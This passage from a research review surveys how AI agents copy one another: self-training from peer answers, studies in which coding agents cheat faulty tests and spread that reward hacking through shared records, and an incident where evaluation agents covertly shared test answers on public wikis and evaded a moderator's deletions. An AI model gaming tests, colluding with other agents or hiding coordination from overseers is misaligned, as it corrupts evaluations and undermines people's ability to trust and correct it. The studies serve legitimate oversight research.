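r = log P(final response | question, own response) − log P(final response | question),

which is positive if a model's own response makes the final one easier to predict. The model then trains on its own response with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). A response with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73.

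Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, but the reason is unclear. The method gives the largest weights to the responses that least fit the group's answer. Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting those responses, but training a model on a response normally makes that response more likely. The gains may come from other parts of the method, such as training later models on responses they wrote after reading their peers' work, or having the models swap places in the order.

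Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*. They had groups of models produce joint answers, trained every member on those answers and repeated the process. Individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%, with larger gains for groups of specialists. The method still used an answer key, because the researchers chose the best round of training using scored examples.

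### When the shared pattern is not the truth

Methods that look for agreement can find a consistent distinction unrelated to truth. Take four claims: 17 + 26 = 43, 17 + 26 = 42, 8 + 5 = 13 and 8 + 5 = 12. Marking only the first and third as true is consistent because each sum then has one answer, but marking only the second and fourth as true is consistent for the same reason. Similarly, sorting political statements by party can be as consistent as sorting them by accuracy.

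Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether this happens in practice. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to reveal what it knows without giving it correct labels. One of their datasets contains political claims rated by fact-checkers, with political leaning unrelated to accuracy. Most methods separated the claims by leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. In another test, the researchers used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a remark that some character agreed with a randomly chosen one. These remarks made the methods less accurate.

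No method performed reliably across the tests. Combining several predictors helped only partly, as did adding correct labels from an easier task. The scoring was even somewhat generous to methods that find a dividing line in the model's internal activity. Finding the line does not establish which side is "true", so the researchers used the answer key to decide.

The main reply is that a pretrained model does not start from nothing. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, argue that pretraining has already taught models concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score

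U = αP − I,

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The reversed labels for the four sums contain no contradictions, but a model that knows arithmetic and the usual meaning of "true" should find them harder to predict. Its knowledge therefore rules out many falsehoods that consistency alone would allow.

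The results support this reply. Models trained on the labels the method found did as well as models trained on correct labels, both in checking solutions to school mathematics problems and in judging claims about common misconceptions. The researchers doubted the result enough that one of them reproduced it independently with different code. They also built a task that the method should fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun.

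But pretraining also teaches models about political leanings, famous names and what most people believe, which makes some falsehoods easier to predict. It seems to protect more capable models better. On the common misconceptions, the labels found with Llama 3 70B were about as useful as the correct ones, while those found with the 8-billion-parameter version were moderately worse.

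## How does rule-breaking spread through a shared record?

Programming agents usually have an automatic test that runs their code and checks whether it works, which voting methods lack. But a test can be wrong, and an agent can sometimes pass it without doing the task properly. Passing it by a forbidden shortcut is called reward hacking. When agents can read each other's submissions, one agent's shortcut becomes an example for the rest.

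Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how rule-breaking spreads through a shared record in 17 preregistered experiments. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round played. About four-fifths ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests of ordinary programming problems to contradict the written instructions. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) built similar tasks for *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*. One asks for a function that identifies leap years, but one of its five tests wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year. Correct code fails that test, so an agent that passes all five must have taken a shortcut.

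Vaid's instructions forbade agents to change or bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs. An agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so it always labelled correct code "rejected".

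### One example is enough

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When this sentence was added to the instructions for lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did.

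In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of the example, because the teams wrote these records themselves and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too.

Experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty, because the researcher decides which agents see a cheat. Three models cheated at these rates:

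| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Most of the increase came from the first example. Luna's rate without an example was much higher than 4%, about the same as the acceptance sentence alone had produced. One example still more than doubled that rate.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

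### A method and a permission

An accepted cheat in the record conveys two things. It gives the agent a method, since it contains code that passes the faulty test. It also suggests permission, since the label indicates that the system approves of such code. Vaid varied the two separately, and the results for Luna from three of the experiments can be set side by side:

| | No example in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
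|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Acceptance mentioned | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Either the example or the permission alone was enough to make cheating common. The example multiplied the odds of cheating by about 29, and the permission by about 13. If the two effects were independent, an agent that received both would cheat about 96% of the time, which matches the result. The comparison is rough because the 68 agents in the lower left worked alone, while the others worked in teams.

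A teammate's cheat may also do more than show other agents how to cheat. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as a snippet with no author, only 12 of 60 cheated. Naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference to these agents, so authorship alone does not explain why cheats in a team's record had more influence.

Like a popularity count, the label is a shared signal, so an error in it reaches every agent that opens the record. When Vaid changed only the record's information about a cheat, the odds of copying it were 22 times as high when it was labelled "accepted" as when it was rejected, unlabelled or disallowed by an audit. In one of these experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. Some of that reduction may be due to the penalty.

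Adding a note above the accepted code to admit that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. Adding a header to mark the record as for information only had little effect.

Agents can still copy a rejected cheat if it stays in the shared record, even though the rejection shows that it isn't allowed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated too. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

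He recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Zhong and colleagues had found that hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Agents that can see some tests but must also pass hidden ones might lose less performance.

Some evidence from a model's internal activity suggests that it treats the label as permission. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity, to recognise when Llama 3.1 8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the label experiments.

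### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid tested whether cheating spreads when agents see only part of a group, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

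Most of the early cheaters must have begun without seeing a cheat, because 11% of a network's 191 ordinary agents is about 21, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did with an empty record. Agents may infer from others' repeated failures that honest work will not pass.

Rule-breaking also depended on the problem. In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, although each network had a planted cheater. The 2% average probably includes these networks, since more than 2% of the agents without a cheating neighbour must have cheated early on the first problem.

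Cheating could carry over to a new task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. Both problems were in the same conversation, so the earlier example was still in the prompt. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record, so most of the difference disappeared. The models' weights never changed, and the notes apparently left out most of what had encouraged the cheating.

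### What an honest agent can do

A warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it came before the system accepted the cheat. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced that number to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. A chat message in which the cheater recommended its own approach had no effect.

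Warnings were much less effective when the cheat in the record had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. An honest agent's note above its own code made almost no difference when the record also held an accepted cheat. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it.

Ozer and colleagues found that an honest example can reduce cheating even if it is not worded as a warning. They formed 420 teams of three agents, running on seven models, and added a scripted teammate to each. The teammate said it had cheated, said it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or said nothing. Averaged over the models, 66.2% of agents cheated after the cheater's message, 62.9% when the teammate was silent, and 55.7% after the honest message.

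The models behind these averages behaved very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 98% of the time after the cheater's message, 78% with a silent teammate and 45% after the honest teammate's message. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. For 86% of the Sol agents, the first code they ran already passed the faulty test, and none of them opened the teammate's message, so it could not have influenced their choice.

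Agents that cheated were also more likely to justify it as normal practice if they had read the cheater's message (13.7%, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent). Some called it "the team norm", although they had heard from only one teammate.

### Do Claude models resist copying?

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments either. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The designs differed in several ways:

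| | Vaid | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did the prompt forbid the shortcut? | Yes | No |
| Could honest code pass the tests? | No | Yes |
| Where the examples came from | The same problem | Other problems |
| Who wrote the first cheats | Mostly ordinary models | Small models that had learned to cheat in training |
| Claude's cheating rate | Opus 5.5: 0% | Opus 4.7: 85%; Opus 5: 17% |
| GPT's cheating rate | Luna: 96% | GPT-5.5: 0.4% |

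Hu's rates in the table are for prompts with ten examples, described as solutions that had passed the automatic grader. The agents therefore received a method and a sign that it was approved, but no rule against using it.

The missing rule could matter a great deal. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 92% to 1% by making the instructions stricter. The version of Claude may matter too, since Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7 in the same experiment. Nobody has tested the same models in both designs, so the evidence does not support a general ranking of Claude and GPT models.

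The ranking also varied within Hu's study. Opus 4.7 copied the cheat 85% of the time when it looked like ordinary supporting code, but only 19% of the time when it looked out of place. Hu and colleagues also let agents revise their code after a failed test. GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in 25% of the tasks it had first failed, and Opus 4.7 in 18%, though both rates varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5's low initial rate therefore does not mean that it would refuse to cheat under pressure.

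Agents can follow an explicit rule even after being told that a peer broke it. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash that another agent had edited a protected test and had either gone unpunished or had its change reversed. None of the three models edited the test in any of 104 runs. This measure is narrower than Vaid's because it counts only changes to the test file. Some conditions also had as few as two runs.

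### When cheats crowd out honest work

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread through a chain of agents, each of which learns from the passing submissions of the one before. Let x be the share of cheats among those submissions, and suppose each agent reads k of them. If x is small, the chance that one of the k is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent that sees one cheat produces a cheat itself, and u the chance that an agent that sees none passes honestly. Each attempt then adds about kθx cheats and u honest solutions to the next set, so the share of cheats is multiplied at each step by

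R = kθ/u.

Cheats spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents honestly solve 80% of the tasks and 1.67 if they honestly solve 30%. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because fewer honest solutions reach the record, so cheats make up a larger share of it. Vaid's tasks are the extreme case because honest code never passes.

In Hu's experiments, cheats mostly became rarer along the chain across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks they persisted in some chains after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one kind of cheat became more common, and the code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

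Code from the sixth agent in one such chain led Qwen3-235B to cheat 87% of the time, compared with 16% for code from the original cheater. Later agents had also built the shortcut into more normal-looking code, so the justifications may not be the only reason for the difference.

A misleading test result can also affect reviewers. Hu and colleagues had separate models decide whether to release each submission. Most of these reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the submission had passed the tests. Reviewers that blocked all or nearly all cheats also rejected some genuine solutions.

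### Rules outside programming

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so other rules may not spread or break down in the same way. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. An environmental regulation covered their purchases, but certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others.

News about a peer company had a large effect on some models, mostly increasing compliance. When the prompt described weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, and this rose to 92% when it also read that a peer had been fined. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok.

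## Does copying shape groups of agents outside the laboratory?

In laboratory studies, researchers choose what the agents see. In May and June 2026, thousands of agents run by OpenAI's evaluation system began leaving notes for one another on small public wikis, websites that anyone can edit. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and the wikis kept most of what they wrote.

### Notes on a German wiki

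Each agent was taking a timed test by itself. It had to look up a number on a public statistics website, wait (typically 10 to 90 minutes) and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the internet without writing to it, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report that Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published with the record on 4 September. But the agents found wikis that accepted edits through ordinary web requests. They left most of their notes on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

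Other agents were taking the same test at different times. An agent on its fourth question would write down the questions and its answers, which an agent still on its second could use to prepare. The first notes, from 24 May, were lists of links. On 16 June the agents began to message one another in large numbers. When a volunteer moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, one agent noticed and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The agents mostly stopped editing on 22 June.

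The researchers found about 18,000 posts. Their public release contains 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages, including pages the moderator had deleted, with the text, username and time of each edit.

Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that many of the agents' usernames referred to OpenAI and that 98.5% of their edits on DSE wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI first said it had not had a chance to review the findings. It later confirmed the incident and called it a case of misalignment, but did not say what it had known or when, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases.

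### Choosing a page and a name

De Marzo and colleagues used the record to study how each agent, on arrival, chose where to write, what to call itself and how to phrase its note. They kept the 1,201 usernames used to write on at least one page about a test question, which accounted for 5,929 edits, and treated each username as one agent. The typical agent was active for about two hours.

About a third of the agents opened a new page with their first edit about a test question, and the rest added to an existing one. The wiki had no index, but a feed listed the latest edits first. When agents added to a page they had not used before, they picked one from the 100 most recent lines of the feed 89% of the time. A page that filled a fifth of those lines was chosen about a fifth of the time, and the fitted slope was 0.87.

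A page's visibility mattered more than its popularity. Among pages that 3 to 11 agents had already used, newcomers were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten lines in the feed as one with a single line. Among pages with 3 to 8 lines, the chance of being chosen roughly doubled once a page had a few authors, but did not rise further with up to fifty authors. Each edit put its page back at the top of the feed, so a page that one agent chose became more visible to the next. In a simulation with only this rule and a 26% chance of opening a new page, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the wiki.

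Agents built their usernames from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, of which 256 were different. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. When the two were fitted jointly, the share of the last 30 names containing a piece had a weight of 0.83, and the share of the 30 names before those had a weight of 0.19. The names already on the page where an agent first wrote were better predictors of its name than the names in the feed.

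A simple model reproduced how often the pieces occurred. In the model, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last 30 names 93% of the time and otherwise invents it. The model produced 252 different pieces and used the most common one 477 times, compared with 256 and 432 on the wiki. The researchers chose the invention rate to match these two numbers, so the rest of the frequency distribution is a better test of the model.

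### Choosing a wording

For the third choice, the researchers took 17 pairs of forms that did the same job and recorded which one each agent used first:

| Kind of wording | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | R4 or #4, for the fourth question | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

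The formula is the response curve with floors,

P(A|ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is form A's share of the uses already on the page. If the page has neither form, ρ is the share among the last 30 uses elsewhere on the wiki. As before, μ_A and μ_B are the floors.

Suppose a page has ten uses, eight of R4 and two of #4. An agent that saw only #4 wrote R4 about 5% of the time, which is the floor for R4. If the floor for #4 is 4%, the probability that the next agent writes R4 is 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%. With floors of 14% each, typical of the typographic habits, the same 8–2 split gives 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.8, or about 72%.

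The floors reflect the model's own habits. A model has no habit for a label that other agents have just invented, so the first writer has more influence over these labels.

### Why each page had its own style

Old notes stay on a page, so an early choice fades slowly. Suppose the first note uses form A and the two floors are equal. Over many notes, A's expected share moves towards one half. When a page already has n uses, the next one shrinks the expected distance from one half by a factor of

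1 − (μ_A + μ_B)/(n + 1).

This factor approaches 1 as the page fills up, so later notes hardly change the share. These are the expected shares of the form that the first note used:

| Sum of the floors | After 20 uses | After 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.28 | 74% | 65% |

Different pages began with different forms, so each page became fairly uniform but differed from the others. This resembles the local conventions that survive in clustered laboratory networks. On the wiki, two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page than if they were on different pages. In the researchers' simulation, the difference was 15 points.

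The patchwork could last because agents followed the page more than the feed. In 348 first uses, the majority on the page differed from the majority among the latest uses elsewhere, and the agent followed the page 72% of the time. When the page conflicted with an agent's own earlier wording, the agent followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the other kinds.

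De Marzo and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes on such a page early can steer later agents, without access to the models or their prompts.

### What besides copying could explain this?

The released revisions show what was on each page, but not who read it. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) partly fills this gap with the wiki operator's log of about five million requests. Of the 1,140 usernames that took part in coordination, 1,034 had requested content before they wrote anything. Most agents therefore at least tried to look at the wiki before writing, which they would have had to do to copy from it.

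The log gives weaker evidence that agents copied particular things. Lütje examined newcomers whose first page contained none of the agents' coordination markers (standard labels such as "G4-STATE"). Among those that used a marker anyway, 40.2% had earlier requested another page with markers, compared with 31.7% of those that did not use one. Lütje first took this difference as evidence of transmission but withdrew the claim, partly because agents chose which pages to visit and may have shared habits. About 60% of the agents that used a marker had no such request on record, so many may have got it some other way.

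The feed may also have mattered less than the analysis assumes. De Marzo and colleagues say that agents did not use search on the wiki. But the log contains about 1.58 million searches, though agents may not have made all of them. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also left traces on a dozen other websites, so they could have picked up conventions elsewhere.

Shared tasks could also explain which pages agents chose. Agents with the same test questions arrived at about the same time, and page names often indicated the task. If a fifth of the recent edits concerned one task, perhaps a fifth of the newcomers had that task and went to its page for that reason. Their choices would then match the page's share of the feed even if no agent copied another.

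Fixed habits could explain part of the pattern in names. "Open" appeared in 36% of the names and "Scout" in 11%. If agents had always used these words at those rates, newcomers would also have used them about as often as recent agents did. But the last 30 names predicted a newcomer's name much better than the 30 before them, and they should have done no better if habits were fixed. Some changes in naming may have come from the test itself, since Lütje reports that it attached a random calendar date to each run. An agent called "Sector61ScoutJan12" may have taken "Jan12" from its prompt.

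The agents' prompts probably influenced their wording too. According to Lütje, four proposed naming schemes failed within hours, while the one that spread used elements already in every agent's prompt. Such a scheme is a focal point, an option agents can settle on because each expects the others to think of it. Proportional copying treats all coined labels alike, so it does not explain this one's advantage.

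Agents may also have learned about the wiki through training. The researchers who found the notes could not tell whether the test was part of training or evaluation. The software developer Simon Willison suggests that if it was training, the models' weights may have come to encode the wiki's location. Later agents would then not have needed to find the site in the feed.

Instructions can determine whether agents read each other's notes. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a laboratory study, four agents shared a storage area without being told that the others existed. GPT-6 Astra agents used another agent's results in 50 of 50 cases when their instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 otherwise. Without the clause, they looked once at the start, before their partner had written anything. The wiki agents' instructions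 are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check for a similar effect.

### Copying and deliberate cooperation

Many of the notes were openly cooperative. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) counted 4,320 revisions (31.6% of those analysed) that used language about passing on information, such as "relay", "cohort" and references to numbered rounds. One read, "Main relay: see LiveRelay page."

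An agent may copy a word because it wants to be understood. How often it copies the majority word offers a clue about its motive. If 60% of the uses on a page are R4, an agent that cares only about being understood should always write R4, whereas a proportional copier writes it 60% of the time. The wiki data are much closer to proportional copying.

But the fitted line averages over many agents. Suppose each agent switches to R4 once R4's share passes a threshold, and the agents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When R4 has a 60% share, 60% of the agents write it, even though no agent copies in proportion to that share. Laboratory researchers can distinguish proportional copying from threshold switching by giving one agent the same prompt many times, but each wiki agent made its first choice only once.

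Murtuza also tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. Edits close together tended to come from the same agent instead. This is weak evidence against cooperation, because an agent could make several edits in one run and still be writing for later readers. Murtuza's first version of the test seemed to show strong coordination, with all 2,286,667 pairs of edits coming from different agents, but only because the program had already discarded all pairs from the same agent.

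OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of a separate incident, reports that shared message boards often began with one agent leaving a note for its own later use. Other agents noticed the note and realised they could collaborate in the same place. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. If the same is true of the wiki, a trained tendency to cooperate could explain why agents left notes, and copying could still explain the form the notes took.

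It is unclear whether the notes helped. Lütje estimates that the first report of a question or answer appeared a median of up to 3.4 hours before a later group reached the same point. Across 510 groups, however, coordination had no robust link to the progress agents recorded. Recorded progress does not measure whether answers were right, and the notes contain no sign that the test gave agents this feedback. Agents therefore had little protection against copying a wrong answer.

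### Platforms built for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo and Garcia analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on the site. They measured how activity and popularity were distributed, how discussions branched and how attention changed over time. Many of the patterns matched those on human platforms, but some were distinctive to the agents.

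These results are compatible with proportional copying, but they do not establish it. They describe the whole population, whereas the rule concerns how likely one agent is to choose an option, given what it can see. A few posts could receive most of the attention because agents copy each other, because those posts are better, or because the site shows them to more agents. People can also take part in Moltbook, and researchers still debate how many of its accounts are autonomous agents.
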